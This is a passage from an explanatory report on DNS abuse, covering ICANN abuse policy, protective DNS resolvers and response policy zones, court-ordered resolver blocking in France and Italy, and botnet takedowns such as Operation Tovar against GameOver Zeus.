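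Apart from regular audits, nearly all of this work starts with a complaint. One audit, which ended in October 2025, covered 21 gTLDs and included the new abuse rules, according to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* (2026). ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) proposes choosing registrars and registries for review based on their abuse figures. ICANN would then check whether reported malicious domains at those companies stayed online for less time over the next two quarters. This is a better test than the number of investigations, because it measures how long criminals can use a name.

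### Did the rules reduce abuse?

The share of abuse reports that led to successful action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024, according to SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*. SIDN, the registry for the Netherlands' .nl, isn't bound by ICANN's contracts, so it has no duty of its own under them to defend.

That is a large improvement in how registrars respond, but criminals registered far more names in the meantime. If the two rates applied to Interisle's phishing domains, about 179,000 domains (16% of 1.12 million) would have gone without successful action in 2023–24, and about 186,000 (6% of 3.10 million) in 2025–26. The growth in phishing would have cancelled out the whole gain. This is only an illustration, since the two sources count different things and the 94% may not have lasted.

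The success rate also leaves out speed. A registrar that suspends every malicious name after three weeks would score 100%, although most victims would already have lost their money. The DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* tries to measure how often and how quickly registrars and registries deal with phishing and malware. NetBeacon publishes monthly figures with dashboards for individual companies. NetBeacon is independent of ICANN but not of the domain industry, because its funding comes from the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org.

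Even fast suspension may do little to discourage a criminal who can replace domain names cheaply. The INFERMAL study linked discounts to more malicious registrations, but it found the strongest association with APIs, which let customers register or manage names through software. Registrars that offered them had about five times as many malicious domains (an increase of 401%). This is a correlation, and large resellers need APIs for legitimate business, but it suggests that registrars could prevent more abuse at the point of sale than by answering complaints faster.

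### Checking the customer's other names

Under the present contract, a criminal with 100 phishing domains at one registrar may lose only the one that somebody reports. GNSO's *DNS Abuse Small Team Report* (2025) lists this as one of three gaps that new policy should address. The others are unrestricted API access for new customers and poor coordination against domain generation algorithms (DGAs), which made the Avalanche operation laborious. ICANN later decided that the DGA problem might not need a formal policy.

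The council started a working group on related domains and put off the one on APIs. In August 2026 the first group published a draft policy, which would work like this:

1. A registrar has actionable evidence that a customer is using one name for DNS abuse. Compromised names do not count.
2. It promptly looks for related names, using information that it can reasonably reach in its normal work. This may include the customer's account and contact details, shared name servers, and similarities between the names.
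3. It investigates whether anyone is using those names for abuse too.
4. It keeps enough records to show ICANN what it checked, what it found and what it did.

The check alone would not require the registrar to suspend a related name. But if it produced actionable evidence about one, the existing duty to act would apply to that name too. Directi already worked in much the same way in 2009.

Each registrar would have to check only its own customers. If an operator spread 900 names evenly over nine registrars, the number Avalanche used, each check would cover at most 100 of them.

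A check can also link unrelated customers, because thousands of them may share a reseller, a privacy service or a popular set of name servers. The draft therefore warns registrars not to assume that one shared detail means a common owner, and to use no more personal data than they need. The GNSO records that some members thought complying with local law was not enough protection, because some countries have weak privacy laws.

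CircleID's *Looking Ahead* argues on human-rights grounds for going further, with clear ways for people to challenge a suspension and a separate policy process to create them. None of the draft's eight recommendations sets up an appeal. That seems a serious omission, since one mistaken judgement could lead to dozens of suspensions when related names are checked.

The ICANN Business Constituency (2026) also supported recourse for domain owners, but it wanted a stricter duty, with mandatory checks and a time limit for them. Most of the working group preferred the existing wording, "promptly". *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, by Alvarez and Hughes, a manager at the security company ZeroFox and the head of a coalition for online accountability, welcomes the draft's aim but also calls for a ban on short-term leasing of domains.

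Bulk registration may matter more, given what INFERMAL found. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025) cites the study and warns that registrars do too little to slow new customers from registering many names at once. Public comments broadly supported new policy on both subjects, according to ICANN (2025). A registrar could, for example, make new customers wait for API access, which would delay a criminal's first large order without affecting established resellers.

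Neither rule will take effect soon. ICANN's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* (2026) gives September 2027 as the date for the first group's final report, which the council and then the board must approve before anyone can put it into practice. The API group has not met yet. Governments had asked ICANN to make both rules before it adds its next round of gTLDs, and a speaker for their committee said in June 2026 that abuse was "still rampant" (transcript in ICANN's *GAC Discussion on DNS Abuse Mitigation*, 2026). The gTLDs from the last round already account for about half of all phishing domains.

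### Europe's rules on knowing the customer

Article 28 of the European Union's NIS2 directive requires registries and companies that sell domain names to collect accurate details of each owner, including a name, an email address and a telephone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying those details. They must also answer lawful and justified requests for the data within 72 hours. The rule covers country-code domains as well as gTLDs, so it applies to names that ICANN's contracts do not cover.

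Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline. Its effect will depend on how each country interprets "verify". Under the directive's preamble, companies should confirm at least one means of contact. ICANN's contract with registrars has required a similar check since 2013, and a criminal with a working email address can pass it under a false name. Registrars would have caught Avalanche's false identities only if they had checked the registrants' names.

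A real identity check would do more, although spammers can move elsewhere, as they did from .cn to .ru. It would also harm honest people more than criminals. A dissident or harassment victim would have to give their real name, which the registrar may leak in a data breach or have to give to a government, while a criminal can use somebody else's. Registrars could limit this harm by checking documents only when an order looks suspicious, such as a new customer's request for hundreds of domain names at once.

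## What can DNS resolvers block when no registrar acts?

A registrar may take weeks to suspend a phishing domain, and ICANN can't make a country-code registry suspend one. The operator of a recursive resolver can act without the registrar or ICANN. Protective DNS is a resolver service that withholds or changes its answers for names its operator considers malicious. It works on names under any top-level domain, but it protects only people whose devices use that resolver.

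### What happens to a query

The UK runs such a service for public bodies, and the Department for Education's *Protective domain name service (PDNS)* explains it to schools in three steps:

1. A device sends its DNS query to the protective resolver.
2. The resolver checks the domain against a database of known threats.
3. If the domain looks safe, the lookup continues as usual. If not, the resolver blocks it.

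Some resolvers rewrite the answer for a blocked domain to send the visitor to a warning page or a sinkhole. Malware's lookups go through the same check, so operators can also use the resolver's logs to identify infected machines.

Once a protective resolver has a new rule, the rule takes effect at the next query, because the resolver caches the true answer and applies its rules each time somebody asks. The main remaining delay is the device's own cache, which should hold a fast-flux address for only a few minutes. By contrast, a registry's suspension of a .com name can take 48 hours to affect a resolver that has cached the delegation.

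### Response policy zones

Many resolvers get their rules through response policy zones (RPZs), which Paul Vixie and Vernon Schryver designed in 2009. Their 2018 IETF draft, *DNS Response Policy Zones (RPZ)*, describes an RPZ as a list of rules in the format of an ordinary DNS zone. A security company can therefore use standard DNS software to send the list to its subscribers' resolvers, and then send only the changes. One list in 2016 had almost 8 million rules and took up 200 megabytes.

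Each rule has a trigger and an action. There are five triggers:

| Trigger | What the resolver compares with the rule |
|---|---|
| Client address | The address of the device that sent the query |
| Name queried | The domain that the device asked for |
| Address returned | The IP addresses in the true answer |
| Name-server name | The names of the servers responsible for the domain, or for any domain above it |
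| Name-server address | The IP addresses of those servers |

When a rule matches, the resolver can take one of six actions:

- reply that the name does not exist, which is the most common choice;
- reply that the name exists but has no records;
- substitute other data, usually the address of a warning page;
- send no reply;
- make the device ask again over TCP, a slower kind of connection, which helps against attacks that use forged queries;
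- give the true answer, as an exemption from a broader rule.

How a resolver blocks a domain can matter a great deal. With WannaCry, for example, a block was safe only if the resolver substituted the address of a working web server.

When several rules match a query, only one decides the answer. Rules in earlier lists take precedence over those in later lists, and within a list, triggers take precedence in the order shown in the table. A company can therefore correct a supplier's mistake immediately by putting its own exemptions in a list ahead of the supplier's.

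An RPZ can't block every name with a short TTL, because TTL is not one of its triggers. Somebody has to detect the fast flux separately and add the names or servers to the list. This limit is probably a good thing, since a rule based on TTL alone would block many content delivery networks.

### One rule for a double-flux network

Suppose that a double-flux service has 60 customer domains. It runs on 300 infected computers, and each answer gives the addresses of five, chosen at random and replaced every three minutes. The name servers' addresses change too, but their names all end in flux-dns.example. A defender has found 12 of the 60 domains and can write four kinds of rule:

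| Rule on | What it blocks | How long it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 known domains | Those 12 | Until the customers replace them |
| Five proxy addresses from one answer | That answer, then about 8% of later ones | Minutes |
| The name servers' current addresses | All 60 domains, at first | Minutes or hours |
| Any name server under flux-dns.example | All 60, and any new domain that uses the same servers | Until the operator changes the name servers' domain |

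Only the rule on name-server names catches the 48 unknown domains and keeps working. To escape it, the operator must register another domain and change every customer's delegation. According to the IETF draft, the names and addresses of name servers are harder to change than a site's own. Under double flux, this holds only for the names, because the addresses already change automatically.

Rules on proxy addresses are more useful when they cover many addresses, because the resolver can block an answer if any one of its addresses is listed. With five addresses in each answer, a defender who has listed 30 of the 300 proxies can block about 41% of answers, and one who has listed 150 can block about 97%. Publishing five addresses protects the operator against dead proxies but makes the answers easier to recognise. These percentages hold only if the pool stays the same, which it rarely does for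 long.

Real operators also use more than one name-server domain. In the network that Bitsight followed through 2024, 42 of the 193 domains were for name servers, so each served between three and four of the others on average. Blocking one is still useful, but much less so than in the example. The NSA and its partners describe a bulletproof host that advertises automatic name-server changes to keep its customers' domains from being blocked.

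The resolver should also take the name servers' names from the registry's NS records, because criminals often publish false ones in their own zone. The registry's copy has to be accurate enough for the site to work, so the draft treats it as the better evidence.

### Innocent names on the same servers

A rule that catches unknown malicious domains can also block innocent ones. If a criminal uses a hosting company's ordinary name servers, a rule on those servers blocks the domains of all the customers who use them. A rule on a web server's IP address likewise blocks every site that shares the server. Resolvers check the name servers at every level up to the root unless the operator limits the check, so a careless rule on a .com name server could block every .com domain.

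A defender can exempt a legitimate domain from a rule on its name servers, because a rule on the queried name takes precedence. But the defender has to know about the domain, and its owner may not know why some visitors can't reach the site. Rules on name servers are therefore best for servers that only criminals use. Before a broader rule is applied, someone needs to check the other domains it would block.

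### Who runs protective resolvers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) started its protective DNS service in 2017. The service is free, and the Cabinet Office has required central government departments to use it, according to the NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)*. Nominet supplied the service until September 2024, when Cloudflare, working with the consultancy Accenture, took over under a three-year contract. Horton (2024) reported in *NCSC awards PDNS delivery to Cloudflare* that by then the service protected more than 1,400 organisations and had blocked 1.5 million malicious domains.

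The service answered 68.7 billion queries in all of 2018 and blocked 57.4 million of them, or about 1 in 1,200, according to Whitburn in *Active Cyber Defence*. In the first month under the new suppliers, it handled 100 billion queries and blocked 350 million, or 1 in 286, according to Accenture's *The National Cyber Security Centre boosts public sector safety*. The higher rate could reflect more threats, better blocklists or broader blocking criteria.

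In 2022 Nominet introduced software that sends a laptop's lookups to the service when the laptop is outside the office network. Computer Weekly explains that a programme called Share and Defend passes the NCSC's threat data to internet providers, which decide for themselves what to block. Their customers then get some protection without choosing a resolver.

In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA offers protective DNS to federal civilian agencies. The NSA offers it free to companies that supply the military.

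Anyone can use the public resolvers. Quad9, a Swiss non-profit, blocks malicious names for everyone who uses its main address, 9.9.9.9. DNS4EU, which the Czech security company Whalebone operates, opened in June 2025 as a European alternative to American resolvers. The European Union helped pay for it until 2025, but Whalebone now covers all the costs, according to TorrentFreak's *EU-Funded DNS Provider Must Block Pirate Sites, French Court Rules*.

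### How much malicious traffic do they stop?

Resolver operators publish counts of blocked queries. Quad9's *Trends H1 2026* reports that the 50 domains Quad9 blocked most often received more than 14 billion queries in the first half of 2026. But a few persistent programs can produce most of such a total. Quad9's *Trends H1 2025* reports that, a year earlier, five domains belonging to a single malicious advertising operation accounted for 6.9 billion blocked queries. An infected browser may query the same name thousands of times, so these figures don't measure how many people were saved from an attack.

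Nominet's *Tackling cyber attacks in the UK public sector* (2024) found that 96.5% of the organisations using the British service had at least one query blocked. Nominet supplied the service when it collected the data, in 2019 and 2020. A blocked query can come from an infected machine or from an uninfected one whose user clicked a bad link, so the figure doesn't mean that 96.5% had infections, but it suggests that almost any large organisation makes some queries that a protective resolver would block.

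None of these counts includes the malicious lookups that the resolver let through, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. That rate depends heavily on how soon a new domain gets onto the blocklist. Suppose a phishing site would attract victims for three days, but the resolver blocks it after 12 hours. If victims arrive evenly, one in six reaches the site before the block. If half of them click in the first 12 hours, half reach it. Spam often arrives in bursts, so the second case may be more realistic.

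Names produced by domain generation algorithms (DGAs) are easier to block, because defenders can list them before anyone registers them. Blocking Avalanche's 832,000 names for 2017 would have required about 1.7 million rules, one for each name and one for its subdomains. That is roughly a fifth the size of the 2016 list. A resolver operator could have loaded them all without asking any of the 60 registries, although infected machines that used other resolvers would still have reached their controller.

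### Ways round the resolver

Anyone can avoid a resolver's blocks by switching to another resolver. A phishing victim has no reason to switch, but software may do it for him. With encrypted DNS, a program can send its lookups directly to a resolver its maker chose, and the local network can't read or alter them. Mullvad Browser, for example, used Mullvad's own encrypted servers by default to keep internet providers from seeing which domains people visit, according to the company's *Shutting down our public encrypted DNS servers and sponsoring Quad9 instead*. Malware can also use encrypted DNS to avoid an employer's filter.

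A protective resolver can accept encrypted queries and still filter them, but filtering depends on who chooses the device's resolver. An employer can control the settings on its own computers and forbid other resolvers on its network. An internet provider has much less control over its customers' devices.

Malware that contains its controller's IP address doesn't need a DNS lookup, so a resolver can't block the connection. Defenders have to block the address at a firewall or get the server disconnected. But the criminal loses the ability to move the controller to a new server by changing where a domain name points.

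By default, a resolver using RPZs leaves an answer unchanged if the domain is signed with DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS answers, and the device requests the signatures. An operator can override this, but a device that checks signatures will reject the altered answer. The user still cannot reach the site, but sees an error instead of the warning page.

Criminals can also detect the filter. Some resolvers save time by not looking up names already on the blocklist. A criminal who runs the domain's name servers can notice that the queries have stopped and move to a new domain. The IETF draft therefore recommends that operators be able to turn this shortcut off.

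### Sony against Quad9

Copyright owners have asked courts to order public resolvers to block sites that people want to visit. Sony's German music company sued Quad9 in 2021 over canna.to, a site accused of music piracy. A court in Leipzig held Quad9 liable as if Quad9 itself had infringed the copyright and ordered it to block the site worldwide, as TorrentFreak reported.

The higher court in Dresden reversed this in 2023. It decided that a resolver does not play a "central role" in the infringement and has the same legal protection as an internet provider. Sony had also not done enough to pursue the company hosting the site. Quad9 acknowledged that a court could still order a resolver to block a name as a last resort, after the copyright owner had tried to stop the infringer and the host.

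Trying the host before the resolver makes sense in copyright cases, because action against the host removes the site for everyone. A protective resolver has less reason to wait before blocking malware, because its users have asked for protection and the host may be bulletproof or hidden by fast flux.

### France and the tennis streams

French courts have gone much further. Article L. 333-10 of the Sports Code lets them order anyone likely to help stop illegal sports streams to block them. In 2024 the broadcaster Canal+ obtained orders against the resolvers of Google, Cloudflare and Cisco. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the principle in March 2026, finding the blocking feasible and proportionate, according to Advanced Television's *Canal+ welcomes Paris Court anti-piracy DNS ruling* (2026). It also held that being able to bypass a filter does not make the filter ineffective, according to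 Clubic's *Vie privée, neutralité, DNS*.

Resolver operators responded differently to the court orders, which covered only French territory. Google blocked the names in France. Whalebone, which did not defend itself in court, blocked its 37 listings worldwide. Cisco withdrew its OpenDNS service from France in June 2024.

In May 2026 the Paris court ordered the DNS resolver Quad9 to block domains carrying illegal streams of women's tennis. The list grew from six domains to 58, and Quad9 refused to block any of them. The broadcaster beIN Sports asked for a penalty of €10,000 a day for each domain, or €580,000 a day. On 21 October the court set the penalty at €1,000 a day for all the domains together until mid-November, which Quad9 said would come to €24,000, according to Van der Sar in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty*. The same court had refused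 to penalise Cloudflare and several VPN companies because they had blocked at least some of the domains.

Quad9 argued that it keeps no record of its users and can't reliably tell which of them are in France. It had tried blocking by location in the German case. Sony got around the block with a VPN, and the German court fined Quad9, according to IT-Administrator's *Angeordnete DNS-Sperre*. Quad9 could have complied with the French order by blocking the names for everyone, but it would not apply that order worldwide. The Paris court was not persuaded that blocking by location was impossible, and noted that Quad9 already filters malicious domains worldwide.

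On 24 November Quad9 stopped serving France. CNews' *Популярный DNS-сервис ушел из Франции, чтобы не бороться с «пиратством»* (2026) reported that it now uses IP addresses to decide which queries to refuse, so some people in France can still use it and some people abroad on French VPNs can't. This weakens Quad9's technical argument, since it now uses the imprecise method it had rejected. Its fear of further penalties is easier to defend, because about 20 similar cases were pending in France. If each cost €24,000, the total would be about €480,000 before legal fees, a large sum for a non-profit.

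Quad9's other argument is about consent. Users choose it because they want it to block malware, and it says it will not alter answers in ways they don't expect. Consent also affects how well a block works. Someone about to visit a phishing site by mistake will usually be glad to be stopped, while someone who wants to watch tennis for free can switch to another resolver in a minute. The court may still be right that blocking deters some viewers, but it should protect willing users much better than it restrains unwilling ones.

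### Italy, Belgium and beyond copyright

Italy's Piracy Shield system aims to block illegal sports streams within 30 minutes. Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reports that the system had disabled more than 65,000 names and about 14,000 IP addresses when the communications regulator, AGCOM, fined Cloudflare. TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* reports that Cloudflare had argued that filtering its public resolver, 1.1.1.1, would slow it down. AGCOM disagreed. The number of names can hardly be the obstacle, since Cloudflare filters DNS for the British government and RPZ lists were already far longer ten years ago than Italy's is now. However, 1.1.1.1 has to serve users around the world.

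Cloudflare objects more strongly to how the names are chosen, and on appeal it called Piracy Shield a "black box", according to TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Challenges Legality of Italy’s “Piracy Shield”, Appeals €14 Million Fine*. The 30-minute target for blocking leaves little time to check whether innocent sites share a blocked address. A court in Lazio nevertheless upheld the €14.25 million fine in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*.

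In Belgium, Google, Cloudflare and Cisco lost a challenge to an order that makes resolvers block streaming sites on match days. Van der Sar reported in *Court Upholds Belgian Pirate DNS Blocking Order, OpenDNS Exit Looms* that Cisco said it would suspend OpenDNS there and appeal.

Quad9 warns that governments and companies will find more uses for such powers once they exist. Enforcing sanctions is already one such use. In July 2026 France's highest administrative court upheld an order that Cloudflare block names under the EU's sanctions against Russia, according to EU DisinfoLab (2026). This may well be a better reason to block a name than protecting a tennis broadcast, but the resolver's users have not asked for either.

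Quad9's departure also takes a malware filter away from people uninvolved in the dispute. Quad9 had received queries from the networks of the French railways, the electricity company EDF and a university hospital in Marseille. Some of these queries may have come from individual employees, but anyone there who relied on Quad9 now has to find another resolver, and many public resolvers don't block malware.

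## How do botnets work without domain names?

Suspending a domain name at the registry or blocking it at a resolver doesn't stop an infected machine that already has the IP address it needs. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines store each other's addresses and relay commands to one another. A well-documented example is GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords from 2011 until police broke it up in 2014. It also used domain names as a backup, so police had to disrupt the peer-to-peer network and the domains at the same time.

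Zeus first appeared in 2007. Its earlier versions reported to central servers, which security companies learned to track and block. In *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues describe the peer-to-peer version of September 2011 as an apparent effort to withstand these countermeasures.

In *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson*, Peterson (2014) gave a federal court in Pittsburgh the FBI's account of the botnet. It had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and some 250,000 were active at any time. Peterson put American losses above $100 million, but this is a rough estimate because most banks struggled to tell which malware had caused a particular fraud. The largest known theft was a transfer of $6.9 million, and the gang also redirected hospital payrolls.

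### How the machines found each other

Each infected machine kept a list of others, its peers, and contacted them every 30 minutes to check that they still responded. It could also request more addresses from a peer, which sent up to ten at a time. If a peer disappeared, the machine could replace it without consulting a central server.

*SoK*, a study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues of the peer-to-peer botnets active in late 2012, counted GameOver Zeus machines in two ways. A crawler, which contacts one machine after another and requests its peer list, found 63,976 IP addresses in 24 hours, but only 8,306 of them answered. Most home computers sit behind a router that lets them start connections but not receive them. The researchers therefore also set up a "sensor", a false peer that waited for infected machines to contact it. The sensor recorded 193,495 addresses, or about 140,000 machines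 after adjusting for computers that had changed address.

Thousands of the machines also served as proxies. The operators chose them partly by location and by how reliably they stayed online. The proxies relayed orders from the operators and carried stolen data back towards a few collection servers. Seizing those servers would have done little lasting damage, because the operators could use the peer network to direct the machines to new servers.

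The operators signed their commands with a private cryptographic key, and each machine checked the signature before carrying out a command. Researchers who had reverse-engineered the malware could read its messages but could not make it delete itself. Storm, an older peer-to-peer botnet, had no such protection, and in 2008 researchers showed that anybody could make its machines run a program.

But signatures did not protect the peer lists. A machine could not tell whether a new peer was another victim or a researcher's computer, because checking would have required a central authority, which the design was meant to avoid. Defenders could therefore join the network and give its members false addresses.

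### Why it still needed domain names

A machine that had been switched off for weeks might find that none of its peers responded any more. GameOver Zeus therefore had a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produced 1,000 names a week under six top-level domains. According to Peterson, the fallback worked like this:

1. At least once a week, or whenever it had fewer than 25 peers, the machine picked a random starting point on the list of names.
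2. It tried the names in order until one answered.
3. It requested a new list of peers from that server and added some of them to its own.

The random starting point made it more effective for defenders to direct names to a working server than to just block them. Suppose the operators hold one name out of 1,000. If defenders block the other 999, every machine eventually reaches the operators. If defenders instead answer on all 999, and a machine accepts the first server that answers, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the operators.

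### What earlier attempts had taught

Rossow and colleagues divide an attack on a peer-to-peer botnet into three steps. Defenders first get the address of their sinkhole onto as many peer lists as possible. They then poison the lists by replacing the other entries with false ones, until the machines can reach only the sinkhole. Finally, they must stop the machines from using a fallback.

The researchers tried the first two steps on GameOver Zeus with a prototype. Machines that could receive connections accepted the sinkhole as a peer and passed its address to others behind home routers. But the malware automatically blocked any address that contacted it too often, which limited how fast the sinkhole could work. In the version they studied, a machine that had received no update for seven days tried a set of fixed addresses and then the generated names. The sinkhole could not forge a signed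 update to prevent this, so poisoning the peer lists alone would have started to fail within about a week.

Seizing the names alone would have achieved even less, because a machine with working peers didn't depend on them. The takedown had to disable both channels at once, without warning the operators. Peterson told the court that the operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours and had changed it many times after researchers sinkholed machines or published its weaknesses. The government therefore applied for its order in secret.

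The spam botnet Kelihos had already shown the limits of a purely technical attack. Researchers poisoned its peer lists in a September 2011 takedown, but it soon returned. They poisoned them again in March 2012, and a third version with much the same design was running later that year. The operators did not regain the captured machines, but they were free to infect new ones.

### Operation Tovar

The operation against GameOver Zeus, known as Operation Tovar, took less than four weeks from the first seizures to the public announcement. Caldwell (2014), in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*, gives the order of events:

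| Date in 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk |
| 19 May | Prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained sealed charges against the alleged leader |
| 28 May | The court authorised the government to redirect infected machines to a substitute server |
| 30 May to 1 June | Police seized servers in seven countries while technical teams took over the network |
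| 2 June | The Justice Department announced the operation |

The technical work began with the peers and proxies. The public copy of Peterson's declaration omits the FBI's plan for attacking them, to avoid helping other malware writers. The FBI almost certainly used peer-list poisoning of the kind that Rossow and colleagues had tested. Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote that study, later presented the case with Peterson. In the slides, *Gameover Zeus*, Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015) thank four of Werner's co-authors on the study.

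Infected machines then began contacting the substitute server. The court let the FBI record the machines' IP addresses so that internet providers could warn the owners, but did not let it record the contents of their communications. The operators tried and failed to regain control during the weekend. By 2 June they had lost control of more than 300,000 computers.

At the same time, American registries had to redirect the generated names to the substitute server, whether or not anybody had registered them. The sixth top-level domain, Russia's .ru, was outside the American court's authority, so the court ordered the largest American internet providers to block the generated .ru names for their customers.

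That left a gap, because three-quarters of the infected machines were outside the United States. If the names were spread evenly over the six top-level domains, about 167 of each week's 1,000 ended in .ru. If the operators had registered all of those, a foreign machine would have had about a 1 in 6 chance of reaching them on each weekly attempt, and roughly half would have reached them within four weeks. The government later asked ICANN to help block the .ru names, and told the court that this had worked. ICANN has no contractual power over .ru, so the blocking must have depended on cooperation.

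The operation also disabled CryptoLocker, ransomware that the same group allegedly ran. CryptoLocker had to reach its controller before it could encrypt a victim's files, so blocking its domain names protected newly infected machines. The block also prevented recent victims from paying for their keys. Peterson acknowledged this but expected it to affect few people, since the ransom notice gave them only 72 hours to pay.

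### The charges against Bogachev

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* announced a 14-count indictment charging Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa, Russia, with conspiracy, computer hacking, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors in Omaha separately charged him with conspiracy to commit bank fraud using an earlier version of Zeus.

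The infected machines could work without a central server, but the gang still used one for administration, which the peer network did not hide. The server, in Britain, hosted a password-protected website, visitcoastweekend.com, with a ledger of hundreds of thefts, and another site where staff handled technical problems. An informant gave the FBI an email address that one of the administrators used, and this led investigators to an account in Bogachev's name. IP addresses used to log in to the account also appeared thousands of times in the British server's records.

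The United States later offered $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest, but Russia has not handed him over. In 2017, Peter Levashov, the alleged operator of the Kelihos botnet, took a holiday in Spain. While he was there, the Department of Justice asked a court for permission to disrupt the botnet and have two American registries redirect its domains. Spanish police arrested Levashov, so this time he was not free to build another version.

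### Keeping the machines

In July 2014 the Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all the active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server. Infections fell 31%, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*. The median country took most of a year to remove the same share of its Conficker infections. Internet providers had more reason to warn people about malware that could empty their bank accounts than about Conficker, which nobody controlled.

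Blocking the generated names also took continuing work. GameOver Zeus's algorithm generated 1,000 names a week and CryptoLocker's generated 1,000 a day, for a total of about 417,000 a year. The *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania shows that the court had to amend its injunction four times by August 2015. Registries were then still receiving new instructions to redirect GameOver Zeus names and disable CryptoLocker's, fifteen months after the operation.

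### newGOZ drops the peer network

A new version of the malware, soon called newGOZ, appeared less than six weeks after the operation. Gary Warner, who had argued for action on fast flux in ICANN's working group, was now chief technologist of the security company Malcovery. He told Krebs on Security (2014) that the new version had lost its peer-to-peer code and relied on fast flux, with a DGA as a backup. It also lacked the old version's rootkit, a tool for hiding malware. Peters (2014) adds in *New GameoverZeuS Variant Found In The Wild* that it was unclear whether the same people were behind it.

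Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* (2014) confirms the change. The control servers were behind a double-flux network that a different group rented out and dozens of malware families had used in the previous year. It consisted of hundreds to thousands of machines, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. newGOZ soon moved to more dedicated hosting, and *Infrastructure Tracking with Passive Monitoring and Active Probing* suggests that the flux network may have been a test or a quick way to start.

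Cost is a likely reason for the change. A peer-to-peer network needs a custom protocol, protection against false peers and constant maintenance, while operators can rent a fast-flux service. A peer-to-peer network is also hard to start with few machines. In the 2012 measurements, the number of addresses that answered the crawler was only about 4% of the number the sensor recorded. When Dell SecureWorks sinkholed a newGOZ domain in July 2014, 177 infected machines contacted it in 12 hours. At the 2012 rate, only about seven of them could have accepted connections from the others.

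The operators may also have decided that the peer network was no longer safe. The FBI and several security companies now knew how to take it over, so a rebuilt network would have needed a new design. Either way, the operators accepted a system that was easier to attack through its domain names.

Defenders attacked it almost at once. The security company Arbor Networks computed future names and registered some before the operators did, as Threatpost's *Gameover Zeus Botnet Rebuilds* reports. Arbor's sinkholes show how the botnet grew:

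| Arbor's sinkhole, July 2014 | Victims counted |
|---|---|
| First count | 127 |
| 18 July | 241 |
| 21 July | 429 |
| After a large spam campaign | 8,494 |
| Last count | 6,173 |

The first three figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *GameOver Zeus Variant Begins Exponential Botnet Build* and the others from SC Magazine. In August, the antivirus company Bitdefender sinkholed five domain names for each of two versions and counted 5,907 and 4,316 addresses, according to TechCentral.ie's *Revived Gameover Zeus botnet keeps growing* (2014). Some machines may have been counted more than once under different addresses, but even the total of 10,223 is about 5% of the number of machines GameOver Zeus still had in June.

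Counting a botnet this way is much cheaper than stopping it. One of the new versions generated 1,000 names a day and the other 10,000. If a name costs $10, a researcher can count the botnet for a day by buying one name, but buying every name the second version generates would cost $100,000 a day. Stopping such a botnet therefore usually requires the registries' help, as it did with Avalanche.

### Botnets with no names at all

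Some peer-to-peer botnets had no domain fallback for a registry to block. Sality, which installed other malware, had been active for almost five years when Rossow and colleagues studied it. Their sensor recorded 912,090 addresses in a day on one of Sality's two networks. Each Sality machine rated its peers on how well they followed the protocol, and did not replace a highly rated peer with a newcomer. The researchers ran a sinkhole that followed the protocol and earned a good rating, but they found no way to remove the other highly rated peers from the peer lists of machines behind home routers.

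ZeroAccess, which also had no built-in fallback, had survived for more than three years, but nobody had yet made a sustained attempt to poison it. The same researchers found it fairly easy to poison, so its long life doesn't prove that its design was strong. Both botnets could also install new programs on their victims' machines, which the operators might have used to recover from a sinkhole.

### Addresses on a blockchain

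Botnet operators can write their server's current address to a blockchain and program the malware to look it up there. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers copy, so no single company can delete an entry.

Glupteba, which had infected about a million Windows computers by Google's estimate, used the Bitcoin blockchain as a backup. If its usual servers stopped responding, the malware searched for transactions from particular Bitcoin addresses and decrypted the domain name hidden in them. In December 2021 Google sued two alleged operators and worked with hosting companies to disconnect the servers. Google later reported that infections had fallen by 78%, but the security company Nozomi Networks found a new campaign that had begun in June 2022.

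A registry could still suspend any name the operators published this way, but the operators could replace it by paying for another transaction. They could not hide the old names, so researchers who had extracted the decryption key from the malware could read years of Glupteba's past addresses from the ledger.

Google's threat researchers described a different use, called EtherHiding, in October 2025. North Korean hackers had stored malicious code in smart contracts, which are programs kept on a blockchain, and used it against software developers they had approached with fake job offers. They updated one contract more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per update. Reading the code is free and leaves no record on the blockchain, so victims can't be identified from it. But the malware reached the blockchain through ordinary companies that provide access to it, and those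 companies can refuse the requests. Some acted quickly when Google contacted them, and others did not respond.

Kimwolf, a botnet of Android television boxes, lost its control domains to takedowns at least three times in December 2025, the Chinese research group XLab reported that month. Its operators then moved to the Ethereum Name Service, a blockchain system in which the holder of a cryptographic key controls what a name ending in .eth points to. No ICANN registry can suspend such a name. However, the record contained a disguised IP address, so defenders who learned to decode it could follow each change and ask the hosting company to disconnect the server.

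### Tor addresses

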